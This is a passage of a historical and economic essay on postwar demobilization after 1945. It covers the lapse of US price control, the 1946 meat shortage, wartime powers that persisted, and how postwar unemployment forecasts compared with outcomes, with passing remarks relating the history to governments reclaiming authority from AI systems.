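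Opponents said that price ceilings were holding back production, and that higher prices would bring out more goods and then fall. The OPA replied that civilian output was at a record and that 1946 would probably be the most profitable peacetime year ever for American corporations. Time reported that in the spring John Small, the head of the CPA, had thought many shortages would disappear within three or four months if strikes did not interrupt production again. The OPA's figures are good evidence against the claim that controls were badly damaging industry as a whole. Controls could still have reduced the output of particular products, since a firm can make record profits partly by dropping products that earn little at their ceiling prices.

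On 6 September 1945 Truman asked Congress to extend price control, and he asked four more times between January and June 1946. Congress passed a bill on 28 June, two days before the controls were due to expire, but with amendments that he thought would destroy price control while appearing to continue it. The most important, from Robert Taft, a Republican senator from Ohio, entitled manufacturers to prices that covered their 1941 profit on each product plus all cost increases since then. Another, from Senator Kenneth Wherry, restored the percentage markups of wholesalers and retailers.

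The two amendments compounded each other. In an invented example, a factory sold a washing machine for $50 in 1941, and the shop added 40 percent and charged $70. The factory's costs have since risen by $15, so Taft's amendment allows it to charge $65. Wherry's allows the shop to add 40 percent again, now $26, so the customer pays $91. A $15 increase in costs has raised the customer's price by $21. The OPA had been requiring dealers to absorb part of such increases. If it had held this shop to its old $20 margin, the price would have been $85.

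In his message of 29 June vetoing the bill, Truman described the choice as one "between inflation with a statute and inflation without one" (Truman Library, 1946). He estimated that the bill would raise the price of a cheap car by $225 to $250 and the prices of household appliances by 25 to 30 percent. Taft replied that the bill gave the president ample power to prevent speculation, and that Truman "chose to take all the chances of chaos".

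Truman seems to have expected Congress to give way. Bowles, by then the director of economic stabilization, resigned that week, apparently to strengthen the president's position. The House instead sustained the veto by a margin of 38 votes, according to Time. A stopgap extension needed unanimous consent in the Senate, and one Texas senator objected. Price control ended at midnight on 30 June.

The OPA itself survived. Truman (1946), in *Providing for the Interim Administration of Certain Continuing Functions*, told it to go on with rationing, which rested on a different law, and to pursue violations committed before the deadline. He also said that it had no authority over current prices or rents until Congress passed new legislation. Truman and the OPA treated the expiry date as binding, although they believed the lapse would do great harm and had staff and regulations in place. Some states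 had prepared for the lapse. In New York, Governor Thomas Dewey at once invoked a state law that kept the OPA's rent ceilings.

### Prices without controls

The United States had no federal price or rent control for 25 days. Truman told Congress on 25 July that an index of 28 basic commodities had risen 24.8 percent in 26 days, after rising 13.1 percent in the previous three years. He attributed only a small part of the increase to the end of subsidies. His message is also at the Truman Library.

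This index covered goods at an early stage of trade. Shop prices rose more slowly because many retailers kept to the OPA's prices until their old stock ran out. Businesses were also cautious because the House had quickly voted to restore the June ceilings, so prices might have risen further if controls had ended permanently. For meat, though, the official figures probably exaggerated the rise. The president of the Omaha stockyards said that 80 percent of consumers had already been paying more than the legal price.

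Truman signed a new law that day "with reluctance". It was milder than the bill he had vetoed. Congress based allowable profits on 1940, a less exceptional year than 1941, and let the OPA keep setting uniform prices for an industry, which the agency found much easier to enforce than a separate ceiling for each firm.

The new law, Public Law 548, also required the government to justify keeping price ceilings, which it had not had to do before. The ceiling on a farm product would lapse unless the Secretary of Agriculture certified each month that the product was in short supply. The ceiling on any other product would end on 31 December unless the OPA found that the product was important to business or living costs. An industry committee could petition to have a ceiling removed and appeal a refusal to a new three-member Price Decontrol Board. The OPA needed the Board's written consent in advance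 to restore a ceiling on an industrial product.

The new law made it harder to keep a control than to drop it. It also set 30 June 1947 as the OPA's closing date, so the agency's officials could not expect to outlast their critics. Another department would have to take over any controls still needed after that date.

### The meat shortage and the election

Meat remained free of price ceilings until 20 August, when the Price Decontrol Board restored them. Ranchers had expected this and rushed their cattle to slaughter over the summer, including many that were too young and thin. Meat was plentiful in July and August and very scarce in September. Truman said that people naturally but wrongly blamed the ceilings for the shortage, when the summer's slaughter had used up the autumn's meat.

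Ranchers and hog farmers also had a reason to keep back the animals they had left. If a steer would fetch $200 under the price ceiling and perhaps $250 once the ceiling was lifted, a farmer with cheap feed could profit by waiting. The corn crop was a record, and many candidates for Congress were promising to end price control. The more people expected the controls to end, the less meat came to market, and the shortage made the controls even less popular. A Gallup poll on 5 October found, for the first time, that less than half the public wanted to keep price controls.

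Democratic leaders panicked. John McCormack, the House majority leader, had led the administration's fights for price control, but he asked Truman to suspend meat price ceilings for 60 days, long enough to last past the election on 5 November. Ed Kelly, the party boss in Chicago, where some 40,000 packinghouse workers were unemployed, also pressed for relief. According to Time, Truman turned them down and forecast that grass-fed cattle would soon arrive.

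Truman soon gave way. On 14 October he announced in a broadcast, which the Truman Library reproduces, that controls on livestock and meat would end the next day. He also explained why he had rejected the alternatives. A temporary suspension would bring a brief glut and then another meat shortage, and a higher ceiling would encourage farmers to wait for a higher one still. Seizing the packing plants would not help because they were empty. His advisers had given "long and serious consideration" to seizing cattle on the farms, but decided that it was impracticable because the animals were spread across the country.

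He blamed "a few men in the Congress" for the shortage. He also told agencies to remove other controls faster, but said basic materials in short supply would stay under control until production had greatly increased.

The Republicans campaigned on the slogan "Had Enough?" and on 5 November the Democrats lost control of Congress. Four days later Truman ended all wage controls and nearly all price controls. He kept rent control, and price ceilings on sugar and rice because the government still rationed or allocated them. In his statement (also at the Truman Library), he said he was ending the controls because sellers were holding back so many goods in the hope of higher prices that parts of the economy might stop working, and because the public had stopped supporting the law.

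### Did voters or the shortage end price control?

Henry Hazlitt, an economics columnist for Newsweek, thought the election had led to the end of controls. In *The Consequences of Decontrol*, Hazlitt (1946) praised Truman for recognizing the vote as a mandate. The timing supports him on the last step of decontrol. Truman had said in October that he would keep controls on scarce materials, but they ended within a week of the vote.

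But most of the system had gone before anyone voted. Truman lifted price controls on meat three weeks before the election, and by 9 November agencies had freed almost all other food and many other goods. The OPA's head then advised him that keeping the remaining ceilings would only push materials into uncontrolled products. Truman may have expected this in October. *The 'Beefsteak Election'* (Rude, 2016) quotes a bitter speech that he wrote but never gave, in which he accused the public of deserting him for "a piece of beef" and said that he was releasing meat and would go on to release everything else.

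The shortage seems to have broken the price control system, while the election decided how soon Truman gave up the remaining controls. But politics had helped cause the shortage. Farmers held back animals partly because Congress had just weakened the law and many candidates were promising to repeal it. The July law would have abolished the OPA by the following summer anyway, so the shortage and the election together ended general price control less than eight months early. A different majority in 1947 could have extended price control, as Congress had done before, but after the November election there was little chance of that.

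Whether officials would have kept their powers without pressure from voters is disputed. FEE, a free-market advocacy organization, argues that planners like to plan, and that without the voters' revolt the United States would still have a centrally planned economy. The OPA's long campaign to extend price controls gives this argument some support. The conduct of other agencies in 1945 does not, since Krug wanted to end the WPB's controls and the War Labor Board's members planned only for winding up the board. Even the OPA's defenders asked for just one more year. In his veto message, Truman accepted Congress's aim of removing almost all price controls by mid-1947. In a 1946 book, Bowles looked to consumer spending and government budgets for future prosperity, with no permanent price controls.

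The OPA's officials could not keep price controls working on their own. They needed Congress to renew the law, farmers and manufacturers to sell at the legal price, and the public to refuse to pay more. They could testify, publish statistics and persuade a president to veto a bill, but they could not make a Nebraska rancher send his cattle to market. An army trying to take decisions back from an AI command system could not count on a similar weakness, because the system could keep ranking targets without public cooperation.

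### The lesson of 1919

Supporters of price control relied largely on the example of the First World War. After the armistice of 1918, the government dropped its limited controls almost at once. Prices soared, and a crash followed in 1920 and 1921. Truman told Congress in September 1945 that the country must not "repeat that bitter mistake", and he cited the same lesson in the veto message. Flamm argues that officials after 1945 relied heavily on this analogy and that it was dangerous to do so.

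The government of 1918 had made almost no plans for peace, while that of 1945 had been preparing for two years. Rationing and price control had also been much tighter in the second war, so Americans had more savings to spend and less patience with controls. A policy that might have worked in 1919 could fail in 1946 because people would no longer obey it.

Truman and Bowles had reason to fear a sudden end to price controls. Phenomenal World's *Pragmatic Prices* (2022), an excerpt from Isabella Weber's book on price reform in China, describes how sudden liberalization after the First World War brought a sharp boom and bust, which policymakers in the next war took as a warning. Truman and Bowles were partly right. Prices rose steeply once the controls had gone, but no crash like that of 1920 followed. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Anti-Inflation Defense Production Act* (2025) recounts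 how Truman went back to Congress for powers against inflation, which became part of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Officials misjudged this demobilization by relying too much on the previous one, and anyone who uses 1945 to predict how governments will treat AI after a war could make the same mistake.

### Rent control

Rent control lasted longer than the OPA. Truman argued for keeping it on the grounds that goods would soon be plentiful but houses would not, and that tenants could hardly wait for prices to fall before finding somewhere to live. The price law expired on 30 June 1947, and a new Housing and Rent Act took effect the next day. Landlords could raise controlled rents by at most 15 percent, according to a case summary from Oxford University Press.

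On 2 July the Cloyd W. Miller Company demanded rent increases of 40 and 60 percent from its tenants in the Cleveland area. The government sued to stop the increases, and a federal district court held the Act's rent provisions unconstitutional. The company had a plausible case, since Truman had proclaimed the end of hostilities on 31 December 1946 and Congress passed the Act months later under its power to wage war.

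In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co* (1948), the Supreme Court held that rent control was a valid use of the war power even though the fighting was over. Justice William Douglas reasoned that the war had caused the housing shortage, by drawing materials away from building and then sending millions of veterans home at once, and that Congress could deal with the consequences. He acknowledged that the effects of war on an economy can last for years, and that a power to address all of them could erase the limits on Congress. Justice Robert Jackson voted with the majority but was more worried, writing that war powers would be permanent if they lasted as long as the effects of war.

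## What did not go back after 1945?

Justice Jackson warned in the 1948 rent case that war powers might become permanent, and he could have chosen better examples than rent control. Employers were still deducting income tax from wages under a 1943 law. Congress had recently turned wartime arrangements for commanding the armed services into permanent law, and it would bring back conscription that June. The Army was also still reading international telegrams, though Jackson probably did not know that.

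Wartime arrangements that Congress debated and chose to keep, like the Joint Chiefs, are weak evidence against the argument from 1945. The arrangements that matter more are those that continued without the knowledge of anyone who could have stopped them, or because stopping them required someone to act and nobody did.

### Higgs's ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs (2012), in *Crisis and Leviathan*, a book first published in 1987, traces the growth of American government largely to emergencies, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression. Christopher Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, divides the process into five stages:

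1. Pre-crisis normality: government grows at whatever rate it would have grown anyway.
2. Expansion: the public demands that the government do something, and it takes on money and powers.
3. Maturity: government reaches its peak size.
4. Retrenchment: it shrinks from the peak.
5. Post-crisis normality: it grows again, from a higher level than it would otherwise have reached.

Suppose a government takes 10 percent of national income in 1939, and its share is rising by half a point a year. Without a war, it would take 15 percent in 1949. If the share climbs to 45 percent during a war and settles at 17 percent by 1949, the ratchet, or lasting increase due to the war, is two points. Comparing 1949 with 1939 would give seven. Economists have argued about the ratchet for decades because nobody can observe what the share would have been without the war.

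Higgs thinks an emergency alone is not enough to start the process. In the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18 percent and jobless men marched on Washington, but President Grover Cleveland refused them federal relief because he believed the Constitution left it to local governments and charity. By the First World War, educated opinion had moved toward an active government, and the expansion of government in the next emergencies met much less resistance.

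Emergencies also change beliefs. Coyne describes how dropping some controls makes people less afraid of the ones that stay. People who gained from the measures think well of them, officials learn to run them in less irritating ways, and younger people cannot remember anything else. If this is right, demobilization can help the remaining powers survive. The War Production Board's quick revocation of its orders in 1945 may have made the wartime income tax look less alarming.

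Higgs particularly emphasizes the people a war trains. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he gives the example of Henry Stimson, Secretary of War from 1940 to 1945. Several men who later directed American Cold War policy had worked for or with Stimson. Higgs quotes a biographer who wrote that such men went back to their law offices and classrooms with the "contacts, attitudes and beliefs they had learned in war service". He complains that economists miss this legacy because it does not appear in any budget. His argument is plausible but hard to test. Able, well-connected lawyers might have risen in government anyway, and anyone in their jobs would have faced many of the same problems with the Soviet Union.

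### The displacement effect in Britain

The British economists Peacock and Wiseman had described a similar pattern a quarter of a century earlier in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). They found that government spending rose in steps, from 9 percent of national output in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955. Spending jumped in each major war, fell part of the way back, and then stayed at a fairly steady share of output until the next war. Population, prices and unemployment did not explain the steps. Neither did the direct costs of war, because the pattern remained when Peacock and Wiseman removed debt interest, war pensions and even peacetime defense from the figures.

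Their explanation, which they called the displacement effect, begins with voters who want more public spending than they are willing to pay for. The public's idea of a tolerable tax rate changes slowly in quiet times, which holds spending down. A war makes people accept taxes they would once have thought outrageous, and they go on accepting them afterwards because, on this account, higher taxes are harder to impose than to keep.

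People also learn things about their own country during a war. Peacock and Wiseman called this the inspection effect, and their main example is health. Bombing forced the government to replace the voluntary hospital services, and after the war the public wanted state health care to continue and expand, which led to the National Health Service.

Higgs agrees with Peacock and Wiseman about the shape of the curve but not about what it means. Higgs thinks emergencies wear down people's resistance to government. Peacock and Wiseman think the public had wanted much of the new spending before the war but had been unwilling to pay for it. They also noted that upheavals do not always leave a lasting increase. If their explanation is right, most of the growth in British spending is weak evidence about whether a government can give up wartime authority, because few voters wanted it to give up the health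 service.

### Why taxes stayed high

Between 1944 and 1948 the federal government cut its purchases of goods and services by 75 percent, from $96.9 billion to $24.2 billion, according to *The U.S. Postwar Miracle* (Henderson, 2010). Federal tax revenue fell by only 10.6 percent, from a peak of $44.4 billion in 1945 to $39.7 billion in 1947. Purchases could fall much further than revenue because borrowing had paid for more than half of them at the height of the war. By 1948 revenue exceeded purchases by about $17 billion, which could go to interest and repayment on the war debt, veterans' benefits and other programs.

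Before the war the income tax had been a tax on the well-off. Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori (2016), in *The Political Economy of Redistribution in the U.S.*, count 4 million income taxpayers in 1939 and 43 million in 1945. The lowest rate rose from 4 percent to 23 percent, and the top rate from 79 percent to 94 percent. In 1946 the rates fell only to 20 and 91 percent. Henderson gives the 1946 top rate as 86.45 percent, which is the 91 percent rate after subtracting the 5 percent that Congress let people take off their calculated tax.

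Withholding, the deduction of tax from wages before the worker receives them, began in July 1943. In *Evolution of Federal Income Tax Withholding*, Twight (1995) asks why a method that most of the public had opposed since 1914 was accepted then and lasted. She argues that it makes political resistance harder, because people feel the loss less when they never hold the money, and there is no single day when the full bill makes them angry. She suggests imagining a year in which everyone had to send the government a check for the whole amount on 15 April.

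Twight, a critic of big government, thinks that officials in 1943 understood this effect and wanted it. They certainly worked to make the tax popular. The Treasury commissioned a Disney film in which Donald Duck learns that paying taxes promptly is a privilege, and more than 32 million people saw it within months. But her argument does not depend on deception. A painless method of collection would have met less opposition than a painful one even if its designers had cared only about convenience.

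The Civil War income tax, by contrast, ended completely when Congress let it expire in 1872. Most people had regarded it as an emergency measure, and the official in charge of collecting it had told Congress that it was the most obnoxious tax of all because it pried into private affairs. A large wartime tax could therefore be withdrawn, at least when the public still found it intrusive and the collector wanted to be rid of it.

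Beetsma and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what happens to taxes if Congress does nothing. In a simplified version with invented figures, a committee chairman who controls which bills reach a vote wants taxes at 5 percent of national income, while the typical member of Congress wants 14 percent. Before the war taxes stand at 7 percent, and the chairman keeps them there by blocking every bill to raise them. The war pushes them to 18 percent. That rate will now continue unless Congress passes a bill, so the chairman has to propose a cut that the typical member prefers to 18 percent. That member will accept any rate between 10 and 18 percent, because it is closer to 14. The chairman can therefore get taxes down to a little over 10 percent, but not to 7.

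The income tax did not go back to its 1939 form because the people who wanted that had to win a vote, and they could not. The price law of 1942 had to be renewed to stay in force, and it lapsed when Truman vetoed the renewal.

The statistical evidence for a ratchet comes mostly from this one war. Federal transfers (payments such as pensions and veterans' benefits) hardly changed when defense spending rose as a share of output, but they went up when defense spending fell. From 1940 to 1950, the net effect was a rise in transfers of almost 4 percent of output. The pattern disappears when the data begin in 1952. An earlier study by Hugh Rockoff, covering several American wars, found little sign of a ratchet in civilian spending.

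### Command, intelligence and the atomic bomb

Money is the part of the wartime state that economists can measure, but several of its institutions and legal powers also survived.

| What survived | Wartime form | Postwar form | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Presidential instructions, no statute | National Security Act, July 1947 | Still in existence |
| Foreign intelligence | Office of Strategic Services, 1942 | Central Intelligence Agency, September 1947 | Still in existence |
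| Atomic program | The Army's Manhattan Project | Atomic Energy Commission, from January 1947 | Commission abolished 1975, weapons program continues |
| Interception of cables | Legal censorship | Secret arrangement with companies | May 1975 |
| British identity cards | Act of September 1939 | Same Act | February 1952 |
| British conscription | Acts of 1939 onward | National Service Act 1947, in effect from 1949 | Last call-up 1960 |
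| American conscription | Act of 1940, lapsed March 1947 | Act of June 1948 | 1973 |
| American emergency proclamations | Proclamations of 1939 and 1941 | Same proclamations | April 1952 |

Truman closed the Office of Strategic Services on 1 October 1945. William Donovan, its head, had wanted a permanent successor, but newspapers had obtained his plan that February and compared it to the Gestapo. Even so, the State Department took the research staff, and the War Department kept the spies and counterspies together in a new unit. In January 1946 Truman set up a small Central Intelligence Group to coordinate the government's intelligence, and over the following year it absorbed most of that unit. The National Security Act then turned the Group into the CIA and barred it from police work and internal security. Congress could see what it was creating, if not everything the agency would later do,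 but the choice was easier because the War Department had kept a trained staff.

Civilians took the atomic program away from an army that wanted to keep much of its control over it. The War Department drafted the first bill, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it because it left too much room for military control. Congress passed a different law in August 1946, and on 1 January 1947 the Army handed its atomic laboratories, factories and bombs to a commission of five civilians. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the military asked Truman for custody of the bombs, and he refused.

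The transfer of atomic bombs to civilian custody is probably the closest any government came in the 1940s to withdrawing command authority over a new technology. The Atomic Energy Commission held a legal monopoly over fissionable material that no peacetime agency had held before, so this was not a return to prewar conditions. The arrangement also depended on the bombs being few, stored in a handful of places, and not needed in any battle then under way. Civilian custody began to end in April 1951, during the Korean War, when Truman transferred nine nuclear cores to the Air Force.

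Britain kept conscription and the United States revived it because neither could fill its forces without it. Parliament passed the National Service Act in July 1947, after a revolt by Labour members had cut the proposed term from eighteen months to twelve. The government restored the eighteen months before the new system started. Congress let the American draft lapse in March 1947 and revived it fifteen months later, after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and a shortage of volunteers. The new law was to last only two years, and the Army drafted only about 30,000 men under it before the summer of 1950.

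### Powers that nobody remembered to end

In mid-August 1945 Truman ended wartime censorship, which had given the government a legal way to read international cables. The same month, the Army's signals intelligence agency asked the three main cable companies to keep handing over their traffic in secret. The companies' lawyers warned that this would be illegal, but the companies agreed. In 1947 they asked for and got assurances from James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, that the government would not prosecute them. They raised the matter again in 1949, and Senate investigators found no evidence that they did so after that.

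The National Security Agency inherited the arrangement, code-named SHAMROCK, when it was created in 1952. By the early 1970s its analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the program in May 1975, when a Senate committee was already investigating the intelligence agencies. SHAMROCK is the clearest failure to end a wartime practice in this history. Truman had withdrawn the legal power immediately and publicly, but the practice continued for thirty years.

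Parliament introduced identity cards in Britain in 1939 for conscription, rationing and security, and everyone had to have one. By 1950 nearly forty government bodies were using the register of cardholders. In December 1950 a policeman stopped a motorist named Clarence Willcock in north London, and Willcock refused to show his card. The courts held that the law was still in force, because Parliament had provided that the 1939 Act would last until the government formally declared the emergency over, and no government had done so. The Lord Chief Justice nonetheless criticized the police for routinely using a wartime security measure. The Conservatives abolished the cards in February 1952, but the health service kept using the register's numbers.

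Price control had a fixed expiry date, which forced Congress to vote on it repeatedly. The identity card law, by contrast, would end only when the government that was using the cards made a declaration, and it did not make one for almost seven years.

American emergency proclamations had a similar weakness. Truman ended the proclamations of 1939 and 1941 in April 1952, when the peace treaty with Japan took effect, although writers sometimes describe them as wartime powers that lasted into the 1970s. In the 1970s a Senate committee found four obsolete proclamations still in effect, along with 470 provisions of law that gave the president extraordinary powers in an emergency, according to Bunk. None of the four dated from the Second World War. Roosevelt had issued one in the banking crisis of 1933, Truman one in December 1950 over Korea, and Richard Nixon two, over a postal strike and the balance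 of payments. Congress passed a law in 1976 to end the powers that rested on them. The American record from 1945 is therefore a little better than its reputation, although presidents did tend to leave emergencies open.

### NSC-68 and the Korean War

Between 1950 and 1952 the United States undid much of its demobilization. In April 1950 a group of officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department gave Truman a secret paper, NSC-68. NSC-68 argued that the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb the previous August, meant to dominate Europe and Asia, and that the United States needed a rapid military build-up to prevent it. The paper did not include a cost estimate, so Truman asked for one. In May he was still telling reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller.

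North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The American armed forces grew from about 1.46 million people that month to 3.25 million a year later and 3.64 million in June 1952. Truman had planned to spend about $13 billion on defense in the fiscal year that began in July 1950, but Congress eventually provided about $48 billion. NSC-68, whose conclusions Truman approved in September, gave the build-up its long-term aims, but Congress probably would not have funded anything on that scale without the war.

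The economic controls came back too. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, the government froze prices and wages in January 1951, and that summer it revived the Controlled Materials Plan, which the War Production Board had scrapped in 1945. President Eisenhower ended the price and wage controls early in 1953.

After the Korean War, U.S. forces shrank far less than they had by 1947. In 1960, seven years after the armistice, they still had almost 2.5 million people, about two-thirds of their 1952 strength. If the United States had gone straight from the Second World War into a Cold War on the scale of the 1950s, it might have demobilized little. The demobilization of 1945 to 1947 happened in an interval of about five years when most Americans did not expect another large war soon.

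Research on the ratchet effect offers one account of how a rival prevents reversal. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a study of American and Chinese foreign policy since the 1970s in which each country's expansion is an emergency for the other, so neither has much chance to shrink. Another study in the collection applies the ratchet to nuclear weapons, with Nazi Germany as the emergency that started the American program and the Soviet Union as the one that enlarged it. That study also has to explain why the American arsenal began to shrink in the mid-1960s, while the Soviet Union was still a rival, so rivalry does not rule out every reduction.

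### Do wars really leave governments bigger?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that war explains much of the growth of government. Sweden fought in neither world war and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest states in the rich world. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and many grew quickly in the 1970s without a great crisis beforehand. *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (Cowen 2021) argues that government grew partly because the communication and coordination that large institutions need became possible on that scale only in the late nineteenth century.

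Cowen's colleague Bryan Caplan found the Swedish example convincing until he saw the figures. Writing on Econlib (2014), he pointed out that Swedish government spending rose by about 25 percentage points of national output during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Sweden had spent heavily on staying out of the war, so it had not avoided the crisis. Cowen replied in the comments that this weakened Higgs's argument further, because Swedish spending had then returned to its long-run trend. Caplan thought the trend had steepened in the 1930s and that spending had fallen only part of the way back after the war. Higgs also commented, complaining that the discussion had little to do with what he had written.

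A more careful test supports Cowen on spending. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, examined about two centuries of Swedish and British data. They found clear displacement in Britain after the First World War. After the Second, they could detect it only by ignoring the existing upward trend, which is the same mistake as in the invented example of a government that grows from 10 to 17 percent. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of growth in government spending.

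Higgs would answer that spending is the wrong measure. He has always cared more about the range of powers a government holds, and a government can hold a power while spending very little on it. This is a fair defense, and it matters more for AI than the dispute over budgets does. But it makes his claim harder to test, because nobody has a good way of counting powers, and it is open to an objection about what should count as a power. Courts that enforce contracts and property rights also use state power to decide who gets what. If a government replaces one set of rules with another, someone who sees the older rules as the natural condition of a free market will see growth, while someone who sees both as forms of control may see only a change.

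In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule question the ratchet as an argument about civil liberties. Many lawyers want courts to enforce the Constitution strictly in emergencies, partly because they expect powers granted then to remain afterwards. Posner and Vermeule ask what mechanism would make powers move only one way. They argue that the officials, voters and judges who allowed an expansion in a crisis can usually undo it once their reasons for it have gone. People may get used to new powers, but they may also react against them, and Posner and Vermeule also consider a ratchet that works in favor of liberty. The end of censorship and price control supports their argument, but SHAMROCK does not, because the argument assumes that the people who can undo a power know it is being used.

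### Which powers lasted

Price control and the allocation of materials placed visible burdens on people who could complain. A rancher knew what the ceiling on cattle prices was costing him, and a shopper could see the empty butcher's counter. The wartime measures that survived mostly imposed burdens that people did not notice, or that fell on too few people to affect an election. Tax withholding spread a heavy burden over every payday. People who sent telegrams did not know that anyone was reading them. Identity cards were a minor nuisance, and they lasted until one man publicly objected and a new government wanted to be seen removing controls.

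The large armed forces and the draft lasted because most voters and politicians thought the Soviet Union made them necessary. Low visibility does not explain why they lasted, since the draft took young men from their families for up to two years. But usefulness against a rival was not enough to save every control. The price controls of 1951 ended in 1953, during the Cold War, much as the earlier ones had ended in 1946, because businesses and shoppers felt them every day.

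Measures that expired unless renewed were also easier to end. Opponents of price control only needed to block a bill, while opponents of the income tax or identity cards had to find a majority or persuade the government to act against its own convenience.

Other secret powers may have outlasted the war without anyone finding out. Historians know about the cable program because Senate investigators exposed it.

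## Which economic conditions let controls go, and why did Britain keep its own for longer?

People disliked price control and rationing because they dealt with them every day, but a country may still need controls that its people dislike. In 1945, many economists thought the United States still needed its controls. They expected millions of people to lose their jobs if the government quickly stopped its war orders and lifted controls. It did both, and mass unemployment did not follow. Britain also released most of its forces quickly, but it rationed food until 1954.

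### The forecasts

The most quoted warning came from Paul Samuelson, a young economist who later won a Nobel Prize, in a chapter of the 1943 essay collection *Postwar Economic Problems*. He wrote that if the war ended within six months and the government again rushed to discharge soldiers, cancel orders and drop price controls, the result would be worse unemployment and "industrial dislocation" than any economy had ever known.

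His reasoning came from John Maynard Keynes. Whatever people save at full employment, somebody else has to spend, whether firms building factories, foreigners buying exports or a government running a deficit. Otherwise goods go unsold, firms lay off workers, and incomes fall until people can no longer afford to save so much. In an invented example, a fully employed country earns $200 billion and saves a fifth of it, or $40 billion. During the war, a deficit of $35 billion and private investment of $5 billion absorb those savings. If the deficit falls to $10 billion in peacetime and investment recovers only to $20 billion, they absorb just $30 billion, and income has to fall to $150 billion, a fifth of which is $30 billion.

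Samuelson hedged more than later quotations suggest. He expected the government to avoid such haste, and he acknowledged that a short, unhealthy boom might come first. He also considered the purchases people were postponing, and pointed out that a man who has gone six years without a car does not then buy six. He estimated that industry could make up the backlog in 18 months to two years, and he thought people would keep postponing purchases if they saw their neighbors losing their jobs. Later in the war, in The New Republic's *Unemployment Ahead*, he proposed that cuts in government spending should not exceed the growth of civilian spending by more than $10 billion in any six months.

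The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal was gloomier. In an *Atlantic Monthly* article of November 1944, which Henderson quotes, he expected at least 14.5 million people to lose their wartime jobs and predicted "an epidemic of violence". On the Pacific Coast, where the war had brought shipyards and aircraft plants, officials feared that a quarter of the workforce would be unemployed a year after demobilization, according to *After the War Boom*, a study of the region's reconversion.

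Some economists who relied more on the history of earlier wars disagreed, expecting inflation and little unemployment. Business executives were also optimistic. In a Fortune poll in May 1944, 51 percent thought their company's prospects would be better after the war than before it, and only 8.5 percent thought they would be worse.

### What happened to jobs

Federal purchases fell from 44 percent of national output in 1944 to 8.9 percent in 1948, much faster than Samuelson had advised. Estimates in *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period* (Hagen and Kirkpatrick, 1947) show government spending falling from an annual rate of $81 billion in the third quarter of 1945 to $39 billion in the first quarter of 1946. Private spending rose by about $26 billion over the same period, about $16 billion less than government spending fell.

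Myrdal underestimated the number of people who would have to move. Between mid-1945 and mid-1947 the armed forces, their civilian staffs and the munitions industries shed about 22.5 million people, a third of the labor force, but unemployment averaged only 3.5 percent from September 1945 to the end of 1948.

Everett Hagen, who led fiscal planning at the government's reconversion office, had forecast 8.1 million unemployed for early 1946, close to the figure the office's head gave Truman. Sapir (1949), who had worked on a similar forecast, compared Hagen's with the outcome in *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period*.

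| First quarter of 1946, millions | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Labor force, including the armed forces | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Civilian employment | 46.5 | 51.3 |
| Unemployed | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Forecasters calculated unemployment by subtracting soldiers and civilian workers from the labor force, so modest errors in those large numbers produced a huge error in the much smaller unemployment figure. They expected 3.6 million too many people in the labor force and 4.8 million too few in civilian jobs, which together would have made their unemployment forecast 8.4 million too high. They also expected the Army and Navy to keep 3 million more people than they did, which reduced the error to 5.4 million. Demobilization therefore went faster than the forecasters had assumed, and the economy still absorbed the people leaving the military.

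Hagen and Kirkpatrick gave three main reasons for the mistake. One was that many discharged soldiers rested before looking for work, which kept 1.5 to 2 million people out of the labor force for a time. Another was that consumers spent far more on food and other everyday goods than the forecasters expected.

The remaining reason was the wartime tax on excess profits, which took so much of each extra dollar of profit that a company in the top bracket could spend another dollar on wages and lose only 14.5 cents after tax. Until the end of 1945, such a company could keep its workers on while it retooled, largely at the Treasury's expense. The forecasters probably missed nearly a million jobs in the last quarter of 1945 for this reason.

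The unemployment rate makes the transition look slightly better than it was, because it leaves out people who stopped looking for work. The labor force shrank by roughly 5 million between 1945 and 1947. Some of those who left were teenagers going back to school or older workers retiring, and many were women, whose numbers in the labor force fell from 19.4 million in 1944 to 16.9 million in 1947. Henderson points out that about half of the women who had joined the labor force since 1941 stayed, and he rejects the idea that women going home explains the low unemployment. He is right that their leaving cannot explain most of it. But if everyone who left had kept looking for work without finding it, the rate would have been above 10 percent, and nobody knows how many left because they wanted to.

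### Did output collapse in 1946?

According to the official figures that Robert Higgs used, American gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produced, fell by 20.6 percent after inflation in 1946. This was the largest fall in American history, worse than in any year of the Great Depression. But private output, which excludes what the government bought, rose by 29.5 percent, more than in any other year on record.

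Both figures can be true. Suppose a country produces 100 units, of which the government buys 45. The next year private output rises by 30 percent, from 55 to 71.5, and government purchases fall by four-fifths, to 9. Total output falls almost 20 percent, to 80.5, although private buyers have more than before.

The size of the fall also depends on which year's prices statisticians use. Imagine a country that makes 5 tanks and 100 cars in the last year of a war, and 1 tank and 130 cars in the first year of peace. If a tank costs as much as 10 cars, output falls from the equivalent of 150 cars to 140, or 7 percent. If a tank costs as much as 20 cars, output falls from 200 to 150, or 25 percent. Munitions have become more expensive relative to other goods since the 1940s, so each time statisticians recalculated the figures in newer prices, the wartime boom and the 1946 slump both grew. This may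 partly explain why Henderson gives a fall of only 12 percent.

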